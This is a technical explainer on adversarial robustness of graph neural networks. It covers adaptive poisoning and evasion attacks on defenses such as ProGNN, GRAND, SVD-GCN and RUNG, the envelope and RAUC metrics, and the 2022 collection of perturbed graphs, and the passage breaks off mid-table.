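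PGD also needed random restarts. Meta-PGD soon stalled, so the researchers started it from a strong perturbation it had found on an undefended GCN. They report that the attack on ProGNN succeeded only with all of these changes. Someone who made just one or two of them could easily have concluded that the defense worked.

### GRAND: holding the randomness still

In every training step, GRAND uses several copies of the data, each without the features of a random half of the nodes, and spreads the remaining features as follows:

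$$\bar X = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} \hat A^k \hat X$$

Here $\hat X$ contains the remaining features, and *K* is the largest number of steps they travel. A network with no further access to the links classifies the result. The consistency penalty compares the predictions for each copy with a sharpened version of the average across copies.

The tuned model used four copies on Cora ML, and unrolling has to store the calculations for all of them. To save memory, Mujkanovic and colleagues used only one copy during the attack and wrote their own gradient calculation for the spreading step. With a single copy there is nothing to compare, so the penalty only pushes the model to make its own predictions more confident. The search therefore runs against a version of GRAND without its consistency training.

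They also used the same random seed in every iteration of Metattack and Meta-PGD. Otherwise, the loss may change because GRAND dropped different features, making it unclear whether the last step helped. This is compatible with the advice for ProGNN because the fixed seed makes the search less noisy, while several auxiliary models keep it from depending on one trained model. An attacker who fixes the seed still has to check the finished perturbation on models trained with new seeds.

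Even so, Meta-PGD stalled on GRAND until the researchers started it from a perturbation that was strong against ProGNN. Starting from a GCN perturbation had been enough for attacking ProGNN, but it did not produce a satisfactory attack on GRAND, which they call surprising. This may be because GRAND is the only one of the seven defenses not based on a GCN, although Soft-Median-GDC is based on one and also needed the ProGNN perturbation for Meta-PGD. It is therefore worth trying starting points from several models. Removing the limit on the number of unrolled training steps also strengthened the attack on GRAND.

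A defense that makes a discrete choice before training raises similar problems. *RGDM* selects which synthetic edges to add, and its adaptive tests include a version of Metattack that differentiates through a relaxed form of this selection. This tests the defense more thoroughly than attacking only the finished training graph. But both versions of Metattack are greedy, so Meta-PGD with several starting points would be a useful addition.

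### Why the 2022 study left out adversarial training

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training. In its basic form, the model minimizes its loss on the worst graph within a budget:

$$\min_\theta \max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \ell\left(f_\theta(A', X), y\right)$$

Mujkanovic and colleagues exclude such defenses partly because the formula assumes that the defender has the clean graph *A*. After a poisoning attack, the defender has only the poisoned graph, and training the model to be stable around that graph may even reinforce the attack.

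The amount of computation is a further obstacle. If each of 100 training steps includes a 20-step attack, Meta-PGD would have to unroll 2,000 attack steps per training run. Its 200 runs would require 400,000 attack steps, compared with 20,000 ordinary training steps for a GCN.

They also considered adversarial training on graphs an unsolved problem that needs a paper of its own. They attributed its reported gains to other techniques, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabeled nodes.

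The first two reasons apply to poisoning. An evasion attack works on an adversarially trained model as it does on any other, because the model's parameters are already fixed. The study could have tested these defenses against evasion alone, but the results would have been hard to interpret. Akhondzadeh and colleagues, following earlier work by Gosch and colleagues, point out that if the whole clean graph is available during training, a model can be perfectly robust to later changes by memorizing it. This can make both adversarial training and self-training look effective. A fair evasion test has to keep the test nodes out of the training graph, but the 2022 study used the standard setting, which includes them.

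Newer versions of adversarial training would be even harder to poison. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization* (2024) trains on graphs that raise both the model's loss and a quantity linked to the singular values of the adjacency matrix. An attacker who unrolled this training would probably have to handle both the heavy computation of the inner attacks and the unstable gradients that made SVD-GCN and ProGNN hard to attack.

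## Measuring robustness, and what adaptive attacks did to seven defenses

A thorough attack on one defense runs several searches with different losses, starting points and budgets, so it produces many modified graphs. Robustness at a given budget is the accuracy on the worst graph within that budget, so the lowest accuracy among the modified graphs within it gives the tightest estimate.

### The envelope curve

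The envelope curve records that minimum at every budget:

$$c(b) = \min_{a,\; b' \le b} \text{accuracy}_a(b')$$

Here $\text{accuracy}_a(b')$ is the model's accuracy after attack *a* with budget $b'$. Suppose Metattack lowers accuracy to 0.78 with a budget of 2.5% and to 0.70 with 5%, while Meta-PGD lowers it to 0.76 and 0.71. The envelope is then 0.76 at 2.5% and 0.70 at 5%. If both attacks lower accuracy only to 0.72 at 6%, the envelope stays at 0.70, because an attacker who may flip 6% of the links can still use the graph with 5% flipped. For the same reason, the envelope never rises as the budget grows.

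Mujkanovic and colleagues also tested each model on the strongest perturbations they had found against the other models and included the results in that model's envelope. This changed most of the curves very little.

Extra attempts can lower the envelope but never raise it, so a model attacked with ten searches will tend to look weaker than one attacked with two. A fair comparison needs similar effort on every model. The lowest of many poisoning results may also be partly due to luck, because poisoning results vary with the training seed.

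### Stopping where the graph becomes useless

Envelope curves for eight models are hard to compare by eye, especially where they cross. The area under the curve (AUC) reduces each curve to a single number. For local attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues took the area over budgets up to 200% of the target's degree. Nearly every target was misclassified within that range, so the area measures how quickly accuracy falls as the budget grows.

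Global attacks have no such natural end. Accuracy keeps falling at budgets far larger than any realistic attack, and the choice of a maximum budget would affect the result. The solution was to compare each model with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that classifies each paper from its words alone. An MLP is less accurate than a GNN on a clean graph, but edge flips cannot affect it. Once a GNN's accuracy falls below the MLP's, the defender would do better to discard the graph, so the measurement stops there. The relative area under the curve (RAUC) is

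$$\text{RAUC}(c) = \int_0^{b_0} \left(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\right) db$$

where $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the MLP's accuracy and $b_0$ is the budget at which the envelope crosses it. Between tested budgets, the envelope follows a straight line.

Suppose a defense has an accuracy of 0.83 on the clean graph, 0.73 at a budget of 5% and 0.63 at 10%, and the MLP's accuracy is 0.68. The envelope crosses 0.68 halfway between the last two budgets, at 7.5%. The area is a triangle with a height of 0.15 and a base of 0.075:

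$$\tfrac12 \times 0.15 \times 0.075 \approx 0.0056$$

The measure penalizes defenses that give up clean accuracy for stability. Another defense that starts at 0.75 and loses accuracy half as fast falls to the MLP's accuracy at 7% and has an area of only 0.0025. The area also depends on the MLP's accuracy. Raising that accuracy from 0.68 to 0.70 would shrink the first defense's area by a quarter, so an evaluation should report the MLP's accuracy and train the MLP on the same data splits.

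Mujkanovic and colleagues scale the area so that the MLP scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%. They describe this scaling in words, without specifying the range of budgets for the perfect model. If the range covers the full 15% they tested, the perfect area is 0.32 × 0.15 = 0.048, and the example scores 0.12. If it ends at the defense's own crossing point, the perfect area is 0.024, and the example scores 0.23.

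The fixed range makes more sense because, with the other choice, any linear drop in accuracy from 0.83 to 0.68 would score 0.23, whether it took a budget of 7.5% or 0.5%. A fixed range also fits better with the published score of 0.02 for SVD-GCN, which collapses at a very small budget. Researchers can compare new scores with the published ones by using the scaling from the released code, or by rerunning the old models and comparing unscaled areas.

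### The design of the 2022 study

The study used the two most common test graphs, Cora ML and Citeseer. Its version of Citeseer has 2,110 papers, 3,668 links and six topics. Mujkanovic and colleagues repeated every experiment on five random splits of each graph, with 10% of the papers for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. Each split had its own 120 targets for the local attacks.

The researchers attacked every model globally with FGA and PGD, adding Metattack and Meta-PGD for poisoning. For local attacks, they used Nettack, FGA and PGD on every model, and Greedy Brute Force on all but Soft-Median-GDC. They adapted these attacks to each defense as described in the preceding sections.

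*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* measures what adaptation added by comparing adaptive attacks with non-adaptive ones. The non-adaptive perturbations were found on an undefended GCN with commonly used settings, or on its simplified linear version, and then applied to each defense. The local attack was always Nettack. For the global attack, the paper ran all its global attacks on the GCN and kept the strongest at each budget. Most earlier evaluations relied on a single attack, so this comparison probably understates how much a typical global test missed.

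### Why the defenses and the baseline both needed tuning

In the first experiments, many defenses did poorly with their published settings. Their designers had mostly chosen these settings against non-adaptive attacks, so a defense might have failed because of its settings rather than its design. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore searched for settings that improved robustness against adaptive attacks while keeping accuracy on the clean graph constant. They tuned on one random split and ran the attacks on the original versions too, to check that tuning had helped.

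They tuned the undefended GCN in the same way. Its hidden layer grew from 16 to 64 units, its dropout rate (the share of values that training randomly sets to zero) rose from 0.5 to 0.9, and the penalty on large weights doubled. These ordinary training choices made the GCN substantially more robust, even though none of them is a defense. Without this step, a defense could have beaten the baseline through tuning alone. Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN had the same size, dropout rate and weight penalty as the tuned GCN, so their results differ from its results mainly because of Jaccard-GCN's filter and SVD-GCN's low-rank approximation.

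Tuning helped most of the defenses too. For ProGNN on Cora ML, the researchers raised the weights of three loss terms by factors of about 7, 100 and 200. They could not substantially improve GNNGuard, or Soft-Median-GDC on Cora ML. GRAND's default settings gave unsatisfactory accuracy even on the clean graph, so the researchers reported only a tuned version.

Even with equal tuning, the comparison is between upper bounds on robustness, which may not be equally tight. Several research groups have spent years developing attacks on GCNs, while each adaptive attack on a defense was new. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that the estimate for the GCN is therefore probably closer to its true robustness. If so, better attacks would lower the estimates for the defenses more than the estimate for the GCN, and the current comparison favors the defenses.

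### How far the scores fell

Adaptive attacks lowered the AUC or RAUC by 40% on average compared with non-adaptive attacks. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases (one-sided test, 5% level). The average drop on Citeseer was similar.

A 40% fall in the area can mean only a small loss of accuracy. In the invented example, if the envelope stayed straight, the crossing point would move from 7.5% to 4.5%, and accuracy at a budget of 2.5% would fall from 0.78 to about 0.75. The 40% average also includes SVD-GCN's near-total loss under global attack, so the fall for a typical defense is probably somewhat smaller.

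The table shows each model's RAUC on Cora ML under the strongest global attack designed for it.

| Model | Poisoning | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| RGCN | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| ProGNN | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| GNNGuard | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| GRAND | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.12 | 0.29 |

Under evasion, three of the seven defenses score below the GCN, and RGCN and ProGNN score almost the same as it. Under poisoning, every model except SVD-GCN scores between 0.10 and 0.13. These differences are too small to rank the models, particularly because a perturbation made for ProGNN lowered the GCN's poisoning score to 0.10. Across both graphs, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that almost half the defenses did worse than the GCN under global attack, and that most of the others were not clearly better or worse.

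SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora ML fell to 24% under global poisoning with a budget of 2.5%, and to 9% under global evasion with a budget of 5%. Uniform guessing among the seven topics would be about 14% accurate, so the evasion attack led the model to choose wrong topics systematically, beyond just hiding the useful information in the graph.

Non-adaptive attacks can give a misleading ranking of defenses. Against evasion perturbations found by attacking the GCN, GNNGuard's RAUC was 0.39, almost the same as Soft-Median-GDC's 0.40. Under attacks designed for each defense, GNNGuard's RAUC fell to 0.15 and Soft-Median-GDC's to 0.29.

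Soft-Median-GDC and GRAND were the only defenses to keep a clear advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their designers had reported. On Cora ML, Soft-Median-GDC had an advantage against evasion attacks but almost none against poisoning attacks, which tamper with the training graph.

The results also depended on the dataset. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora ML, which was generally harder to defend against local attacks. Most designers had developed their defenses on these two citation graphs, so Mujkanovic and colleagues ask whether robustness might be even worse on other datasets. Under global attacks, the models misclassified nodes at about the same rate regardless of how many links they had, contrary to the common view that such attacks mainly break nodes with few links.

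#### Accuracy and robustness

In image classification, training a model to be robust often makes it less accurate on ordinary images. Mujkanovic and colleagues found no such trade-off in the graph models they tested. The models with the highest accuracy on the clean graph also tended to have the highest RAUC. They note that stronger defenses might still reveal a trade-off.

RAUC is poorly suited to settling this question because the score includes clean accuracy. If the envelope in the invented example were 0.02 higher at every budget, the area would grow by 28%, even though the model would lose as many points to attacks as before. Some of the correlation would therefore appear even if robustness and accuracy were unrelated. Comparing the points lost at each budget would separate robustness from accuracy.

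### RUNG, a later defense with an adaptive test

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) built on the 2022 results in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*. They observed that the soft median and two other methods resisted adaptive attacks better than most defenses but still failed at large budgets. Their explanation is that all three approximately minimize a penalty that grows in proportion to the difference between linked nodes. Under this penalty, each neighbor the attacker adds pulls on a node with the same force, however different it is, so the total pull grows as the attacker adds links.

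Their defense, RUNG, cuts off the pull at a threshold γ. Let $y_{ij}$ be the difference between the current descriptions of nodes *i* and *j*, after dividing each by the square root of its node's degree. Up to a constant factor, the link's weight is

$$W_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{y_{ij}} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)$$

Multiplying the weight by the difference gives the pull, which is $1 - y_{ij}/\gamma$ below the threshold and zero above it. With γ = 3, the value in the main experiments, a neighbor at a distance of 0.5 has a pull of 0.83, one at 2 has a pull of 0.33, and one at 3.5 has none. Without the cutoff, all three would have a pull of 1.

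RUNG first computes class scores for each node from that node's features alone, then passes the scores through ten layers of this weighted averaging. Each layer mixes the original scores back in. RUNG shares this structure with APPNP, an undefended GNN that spreads class scores along the links using a form of PageRank.

#### Local attacks

Hou and colleagues used the same two graphs and split proportions as the 2022 study, and averaged their results over five splits. They ran PGD directly on each trained model. The table shows the percentage of target nodes each model still classified correctly under local evasion attacks with budgets set relative to the target's degree. It includes six of the seven defenses from 2022 and a version of RUNG without the cutoff.

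| Model | Citeseer, 100% | Citeseer, 200% | Cora ML, 100% | Cora ML, 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 6.7 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| APPNP (undefended) | 16.7 | 0.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 6.7 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| RGCN | 10.0 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| ProGNN | 10.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| GNNGuard | 18.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| GRAND | 16.7 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Soft median | 56.0 | 3.3 | 46.7 | 8.7 |
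| RUNG without cutoff | 67.3 | 26.0 | 53.3 | 14.0 |
| RUNG | 67.3 | 61.3 | 70.7 | 69.3 |
| MLP | 69.3 | 69.3 | 72.6 | 72.6 |

Most of the older defenses failed here too. GNNGuard and GRAND kept about ten points more than the GCN on Citeseer at a budget of 100%, but APPNP did about as well with no defense. The choice of baseline can therefore make a defense look more effective than it is, so a defense built on a different architecture from the baseline's should also be compared with its own architecture undefended.

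RUNG was far more robust than the other defenses at large budgets, but on Citeseer the cutoff made no difference at a budget of 100%. At 200%, it accounted for about 60% of RUNG's lead over the soft median, but an attacker with that budget can change enough links to alter a node's correct class. The MLP, which ignores the graph, was better than RUNG at both budgets in the table. On Cora ML, RUNG classified 75.3% of targets correctly at a budget of 20%, more than the MLP, and the two were level at 50%. At larger budgets, the MLP was better.

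#### Global attacks, measured by area

Hou and colleagues reported global results as accuracy at six budgets from 0 to 40%. Applying the RAUC formula to these figures, without the final scaling, gives the areas below. The crossing point is the budget at which a model's accuracy falls to that of the MLP, which was 65.0% on Cora ML and 67.7% on Citeseer.

| Model | Cora ML, area | Cora ML, crossing | Citeseer, area | Citeseer, crossing |
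|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 0.0125 | 15.3% | 0.0014 | 4.1% |
| GNNGuard | 0.0125 | 17.3% | 0.0008 | 3.5% |
| GRAND | 0.0141 | 16.3% | 0.0015 | 4.3% |
| Soft median | 0.0234 | 26.7% | 0.0018 | 5.4% |
| RUNG | 0.0295 | above 40% | 0.0050 | 19.5% |

The areas are much smaller on Citeseer because using the graph improves accuracy less there. The GCN's clean accuracy was only 7 points above the MLP's, compared with 20 points on Cora ML. RAUC scores are therefore not directly comparable across datasets.

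RUNG had the largest area on both graphs. On Cora ML, most of its advantage over the soft median came from large budgets, where Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is greater. With a budget of 5% of the links, RUNG's accuracy was 78.9% and the soft median's was 78.6%, but at 40% the figures were 65.1% and 58.1%. Hou and colleagues also ran PRBCD on arXiv, where RUNG kept 61.2% accuracy with 10% of the links changed, compared with 41.8% for a GCN.

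RUNG's results give some evidence of a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy, which the 2022 comparison did not show. Lowering γ removes more links, which generally makes the model more robust but less accurate on the clean graph. Hou and colleagues chose the most robust setting that lowered clean accuracy by less than about one point.

#### How hard the test was

Hou and colleagues made their attack on RUNG adaptive by running PGD directly on the defended model. The search responded to the defense by selecting links between nodes with small differences. They also tried perturbations found on other models, all of which did less damage than the direct attack. These tests provide considerably stronger evidence of robustness than most defenses had in 2022.

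But the cutoff gives a pair of nodes zero weight once their difference reaches γ, so a link between them has no gradient in that layer. As with GNNGuard, flipping links elsewhere in the graph can bring the difference back below γ. Hou and colleagues describe the general PGD procedure but no special treatment of this cutoff. An attacker could raise γ during the search, or start from a perturbation that worked on the version without the cutoff, and then run the final test with the original γ.

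In the local results on Cora ML, accuracy stayed at 69.3% when the budget rose from 150% to 200%. This may be a warning sign, since a search that lacks useful gradients can produce this result. Accuracy can also level off because the defense works. Once RUNG has cut every hostile link, the node's own features still support a prediction about as good as the MLP's. Greedy Brute Force could help distinguish these explanations. Hou and colleagues chose PGD because it had been the strongest attack in most of the 2022 settings, but brute force had usually been stronger for local attacks.

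The 2022 results for older defenses also suggest that tailoring the search further would matter. In those results, GNNGuard's RAUC for global evasion on Cora ML was 29% below the GCN's, but the two are equal when computed from the RUNG experiments. The soft median's RAUC was 38% above the GCN's in the 2022 results and 87% above it in the RUNG experiments. Differences in model settings and budget ranges explain some of this, but weaker attacks on the defenses in the RUNG experiments would produce the same pattern.

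The poisoning results warrant even more caution. Hou and colleagues say they used PGD for poisoning, but they don't describe computing gradients through training, which usually made global poisoning stronger in 2022. On Citeseer with a 40% budget, RUNG's accuracy was 69.7% under poisoning and 65.3% under evasion, so the poisoning attack did less damage than an attack on the trained model.

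## Checking a new defense against the 2022 collection of perturbed graphs

Designing an adaptive attack can take days. Reusing existing perturbed graphs is much quicker, and Mujkanovic and colleagues published theirs for this purpose. They call the collection a unit test, the programming term for a quick automatic check of one piece of software. It gives a first impression of a model's robustness, and only a defense that passes needs further testing, with an adaptive attack designed for it.

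### What the collection contains

The graphs are modified versions of Cora ML and Citeseer. Each dataset comes with the five random splits from the 2022 study. Each split has perturbations made against the undefended GCN and each of the seven defenses. Each of these eight source models has an evasion set and a poisoning set, with budgets up to 15% of the links. All the attacks are global and leave the papers' words unchanged.

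The collection contains 160 sets of perturbed graphs, one for each combination of two datasets, five splits, eight sources and two kinds of attack. *GPromptShield* and *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) both count about 2,700 graphs in total, so a typical set has about 17 graphs with different budgets.

The whole collection is a single NumPy file. The *GOOD-AT* repository by likuanppd, the account of Li's first author, includes a copy and scripts that run the test on several defenses. One example loads a Cora graph with 415 flips, or 8.2% of the links. Starting from a working script is safer than writing a new loader, because a flip identifies its two papers only by number, and the same numbers refer to different papers if the order changes.

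### Running the test

The procedure is as follows:

1. Load the clean graph, features, labels and split that belong to each perturbed graph. Check that the perturbed graph differs from the clean one by the expected number of flips.
2. Choose the defense's settings without looking at its results on the collection. Tune an undefended GCN with the same effort.
3. For the evasion sets, train each model once per split on the clean graph and fix its parameters. Then run the complete defense, including any preprocessing, on every perturbed graph from that split.
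4. For the poisoning sets, train a new model on each perturbed graph and test it on the same graph.
5. Within each split, find the lowest accuracy at each budget across all eight sources, which gives the envelope curve. Average over the splits afterwards.
6. Compare the curves, or their RAUC scores, with those of the GCN.

The order in step 5 matters. Suppose graphs from one source lower a defense's accuracy to 0.70 on one split and 0.76 on another, while graphs from a second source lower it to 0.75 and 0.71. Taking the minimum within each split gives 0.70 and 0.71, which average 0.705. Averaging each source over the splits first gives 0.73 for both sources, which understates the drop in accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

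Nearly all the computing time goes into the poisoning sets, which require training about 1,350 models. The evasion sets require only ten, five for each dataset. On a single machine, the poisoning runs take under four hours if each model trains in ten seconds, but almost five days if each takes five minutes. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel.

Step 3 is hard to apply to defenses that learn a new graph during training. Li and colleagues left ProGNN out of their evasion results because it would have to train on a perturbed graph to clean it up, which would turn the evasion attack into a poisoning attack. The 2022 study did report an evasion score for ProGNN, so anyone testing a similar defense should state what the model does with a graph that arrives after training.

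### How well the perturbations transfer

The collection contains only perturbations made for other models, so it tests a new defense well only if those perturbations transfer to it. Mujkanovic and colleagues measured transfer by applying the global attacks designed for each of eight models to all the others. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and attack type, the attack designed for the model did the most damage. The exception was the undefended GCN under poisoning, where the perturbations made for ProGNN did slightly more damage.

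Some perturbations still transferred well, particularly those made for ProGNN. For poisoning, RGCN and ProGNN were nearly the best pair of models to take perturbations from. ProGNN's perturbations plausibly transferred well because the search for them started from a perturbation made for the GCN and had to work across several random seeds, which favors flips that harm many models.

Li and colleagues later ran the collection on their own trained versions of the same models. The table shows RAUC scores on Cora ML, with lower scores meaning more damage. For each model, it compares the graphs made for that model with the most damaging graphs made for any other model.

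| Model | Poisoning, own graphs | Poisoning, worst of the others | Evasion, own graphs | Evasion, worst of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 0.15 | 0.11 (ProGNN) | 0.34 | 0.32 (RGCN) |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.23 | 0.13 (GNNGuard) | 0.36 | 0.34 (GNNGuard) |
| SVD-GCN | 0.03 | 0.20 (ProGNN) | 0.02 | 0.30 (GNNGuard) |
| RGCN | 0.14 | 0.16 (ProGNN) | 0.31 | 0.34 (GCN) |
| ProGNN | 0.12 | 0.13 (Soft-Median-GDC) | not tested | not tested |
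| GNNGuard | 0.19 | 0.18 (ProGNN) | 0.37 | 0.41 (Jaccard-GCN) |
| GRAND | 0.21 | 0.20 (ProGNN) | 0.41 | 0.42 (GNNGuard, RGCN) |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.26 | 0.24 (RGCN) | 0.42 | 0.44 (GCN, RGCN) |

A model's own graphs were the most damaging in only eight of these 15 cases, far fewer than in the original study. This is probably because the perturbations were optimized against particular trained models, and a newly trained GCN or GNNGuard has different weights and perhaps different settings. Rerunning the test is therefore partly a transfer attack, even for the seven defenses in the collection. The GCN's evasion score against its own graphs also rose, from 0.21 in the 2022 study to 0.34 here, although differences in tuning and in the scaling of RAUC may explain some of this.

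The finding about the best pair is better supported. Poisoning graphs built against RGCN and ProGNN were the most damaging for six of the eight models. The exceptions were SVD-GCN, which was vulnerable mainly to graphs built against itself, and Jaccard-GCN, which did much worse on those built against GNNGuard. The Jaccard-GCN result makes sense because the attack on GNNGuard favors links between similar papers, and such links also pass the Jaccard filter.

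Someone with little time could first test the defense on the graphs from RGCN and ProGNN, since a failure on them is enough to show that the defense isn't robust. If it withstands those, they would still need to test it on the graphs from the other six sources.

### Why a failure proves more than a pass

As with any attack, accuracy on these graphs is an upper bound on robustness. If a defense drops to 60% accuracy on a graph with 5% of the links changed, a claim that it keeps 75% accuracy at that budget is false.

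A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, as SVD-GCN shows. Suppose Entezari and colleagues had invented it after 2022 and tested it on a collection with no graphs made for it. Under poisoning, its lowest score in the table would have been 0.20, compared with 0.11 for the undefended GCN, so it would have looked almost twice as robust. Under evasion, the two would have scored about the same, at 0.30 and 0.32. (These are scores for one source at a time, so the full envelope would be slightly lower for both models.) A paper could easily have claimed from these results that low-rank approximation protects against poisoning. The graphs made for SVD-GCN lower its scores to 0.03 under poisoning and 0.02 under evasion.

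The graphs made to attack SVD-GCN are close to harmless for the other seven models. Under poisoning, those models scored between 0.47 and 0.58 on them, whereas a GCN that lost no accuracy would have scored 0.61. The attack on SVD-GCN favors links to hubs, which do little to a GCN, so stronger attacks on ordinary models would not have found these graphs. If a new defense has its own unusual weakness, the collection could miss it, because it cannot contain graphs made for that defense.

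A model that memorized the clean graph during training would also pass the evasion half, so a high evasion score needs to be backed by an evaluation that keeps the test papers and their links out of training.

The collection is still a much harder test than earlier perturbed graphs. *Resilient Graph Neural Networks* (Eliasof, Murari and colleagues, 2023) tested several models on ready-made Metattack graphs of Cora. With 5% of the links changed, SVD-GCN was 78.4% accurate and the GCN 76.6%, so the defense appeared to help a little. The adaptive poisoning attack from 2022 reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24% on nearly the same data with half as many links changed.

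### Mistakes that make a defense look better

Most mistakes in using the collection weaken the attack, which makes the defense look stronger than it is. The best safeguard is to run an undefended GCN through the same code. If it also stays accurate on the perturbed graphs, something is probably wrong with the setup.

The most common risk is combining a perturbed graph with the wrong data. There are several versions of Cora, and the one in the collection has 2,485 papers and 5,069 links. *GPromptShield* also uses the collection's Cora ML graphs, but one of its tables lists Cora ML with 2,810 papers and 7,981 links. This may just be an error in the table. If someone applied the flips to the larger version, however, every paper number in the flips would also exist there, so the code might run without an error while connecting the wrong papers. The flips would then be little better than random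 ones. When the collection supplies whole graphs, counting the differences between the clean and perturbed graphs catches this mistake, because the count would be in the thousands instead of, say, 253 for a 5% budget.

Using the right graph with the wrong split is harder to notice. About 248 papers in Cora ML have labels for training, and a new random split would share only about 25 of them with the original. Gradient-based poisoning attacks place most of their flips around the labeled papers, as Yoon and colleagues found for Metattack. With a different split, most of those flips surround papers whose labels the model never sees in training. If a GCN loses much less accuracy under poisoning than in the published results, that is a sign of mismatched splits. Evasion results are affected less, since about 80% of the test papers would be the same by chance. Eliasof and colleagues correctly kept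 the split that came with each attack, and warned that a model's clean accuracy can therefore differ between their experiments.

Swapping the evasion and poisoning sets has a similar effect. A model trained on the clean graph may lose little accuracy on the poisoning sets, because their flips work largely through training. Retraining on the evasion sets gives a defense a chance to adjust to their perturbations. On Cora ML, the GCN's RAUC was much lower under poisoning than under evasion in both the 2022 study and the rerun by Li and colleagues. If a new run gives similar scores for the two, or a lower score under evasion, the sets may have been swapped.

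Tuning on the collection is a subtler problem. The graphs are public and never change, so a designer can try dozens of thresholds and keep the one that happens to remove the most harmful links in these graphs. The score then measures how well the defense fits the collection. One warning sign is that the defense does much worse on fresh perturbations from the same kind of attack, such as a new PGD run against a GCN on a sixth split. Another is that its settings vary with the budget, because a defender doesn't know how many links the attacker has changed. likuanppd used the same settings at every perturbation rate. Choosing settings by validation accuracy on a poisoned graph is legitimate, since a real defender could do that, but the GCN's settings have to be chosen the same way.

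The last mistake is to draw conclusions about other kinds of graph from this collection. Both of its datasets are small citation networks in which papers mostly cite others on the same topic. Even among citation networks, the best attack varies. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, which tested eight defended models, SGA did best in six of ten comparisons on Cora, Nettack in nine of ten on Citeseer, and a version of PRBCD in eight of ten on PubMed. They also tested graphs in which linked nodes mostly belong to different classes. On one of these, Squirrel, FGA's average success rate against the defenses was 18.2% for evasion and 29.6% for poisoning.

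A filter that removes links between dissimilar nodes could substantially reduce accuracy on a graph like Squirrel even without an attack, and the collection would not reveal this. The collection also doesn't cover local attacks, changes to features, or attacks that add nodes. A designer making claims about social networks or product networks has to build perturbed graphs from those networks.

### How later defenses used the collection

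Eliasof and colleagues used the poisoning sets to test CSGNN, a network that updates the node features and the adjacency matrix together, layer by layer. Its adjacency updates are guaranteed not to increase the difference between a clean and a perturbed matrix from one layer to the next, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. They plotted each model's accuracy relative to a GCN at each budget, and CSGNN did better than the other models they compared. On standard Metattack graphs with 25% of the links in Cora changed, CSGNN's accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 69.7% for ProGNN and 47.5% for the GCN.

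None of the attacks in these experiments was designed against CSGNN. Eliasof and colleagues acknowledge that a defense and an adaptive attack on it should ideally be developed together, and say that designing such an attack is generally not straightforward. This is fair, but it leaves CSGNN in the position SVD-GCN would have been in if the collection had no graphs perturbed specifically against it. CSGNN's guarantee doesn't replace such a test, because it keeps the perturbation of the matrix from growing, but a perturbation that stays the same size can still change a label.

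#### GOOD-AT and self-training

Li and colleagues built GOOD-AT, a defense against evasion that learns to recognize an attacker's links. They run PGD against a GCN many times, using the tanh logit margin, and after each run they train a small network as a detector to distinguish the links PGD changed from the original ones. The final version has 20 detectors. GOOD-AT deletes any link that at least one detector flags from each incoming graph and gives the rest to the GCN.

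Against poisoning, they use a separate method based on self-training. A network that does not use the links predicts labels for the test papers, and the method keeps the most confident predictions in each class. It then cuts the links between training and test papers and trains a GNN on the test papers with their predicted labels.

Both did very well on the collection. The table gives the range of RAUC scores on Cora ML across the eight sources.

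| Model | Poisoning | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0.32 to 0.58 |
| Self-training | 0.45 to 0.47 | not tested |
| GOOD-AT | not tested | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| GCN with no loss of accuracy | 0.61 | 0.61 |

These scores may somewhat overstate GOOD-AT's robustness. Its detectors learned from links chosen by PGD, which was also the strongest global evasion attack on nearly every model in the 2022 study, so the evasion graphs probably resemble the detectors' training data. The detectors also saw the clean links as examples of what to keep, so they may have memorized the clean graph. To address this, Li and colleagues repeated the evaluation with the test papers removed during training, and GOOD-AT still outperformed the other defenses.

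The self-training result reflects the collection as much as the defense. Changing links can't affect the guessed labels, because the network that produces them doesn't use the links, and most of the poisoning flips surround training papers that the method has cut off. None of the eight source models works this way, so there was no reason for any attack in the collection to target the links between test papers. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker can get around the method simply by restricting the flips to these links, and conclude that poisoning attacks need to be adapted to self-training.

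They also built their own adaptive attacks. One attack on GOOD-AT used only links that the detectors would not flag, and another added the detectors' output to PGD's loss as a penalty. For self-training, they spread the flips across the whole graph. The attacks reduced the robustness of both defenses but became much weaker, and the ones against GOOD-AT no longer worked even on an undefended GCN.

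Li and colleagues hypothesize, based on experiments rather than a proof, that this is a general trade-off in which the most harmful links are also the easiest to detect. An attack that can't harm an undefended GCN might also have failed because the search got stuck, so the strength of this evidence depends on how thorough the search was. Still, these tests evaluate the defense far better than the collection alone could.

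#### GPromptShield

*GPromptShield* proposes two defenses for a newer kind of model, in which a large GNN is trained once, frozen, and then adapted to a new task by adding a small set of trainable numbers, called a prompt, to the node features. The first defense gives extra prompts to nodes that look suspicious, for instance because their neighbors have dissimilar features. The second tunes the prompt on labels predicted by a network that ignores the links, much like self-training.

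The experiments use poisoning graphs made for SVD-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN. The accuracies below are for a GNN pretrained with the GraphMAE method and given five labeled papers per class, and each range covers the graphs made for all four defenses.

| Prompt method | Cora ML | Citeseer |
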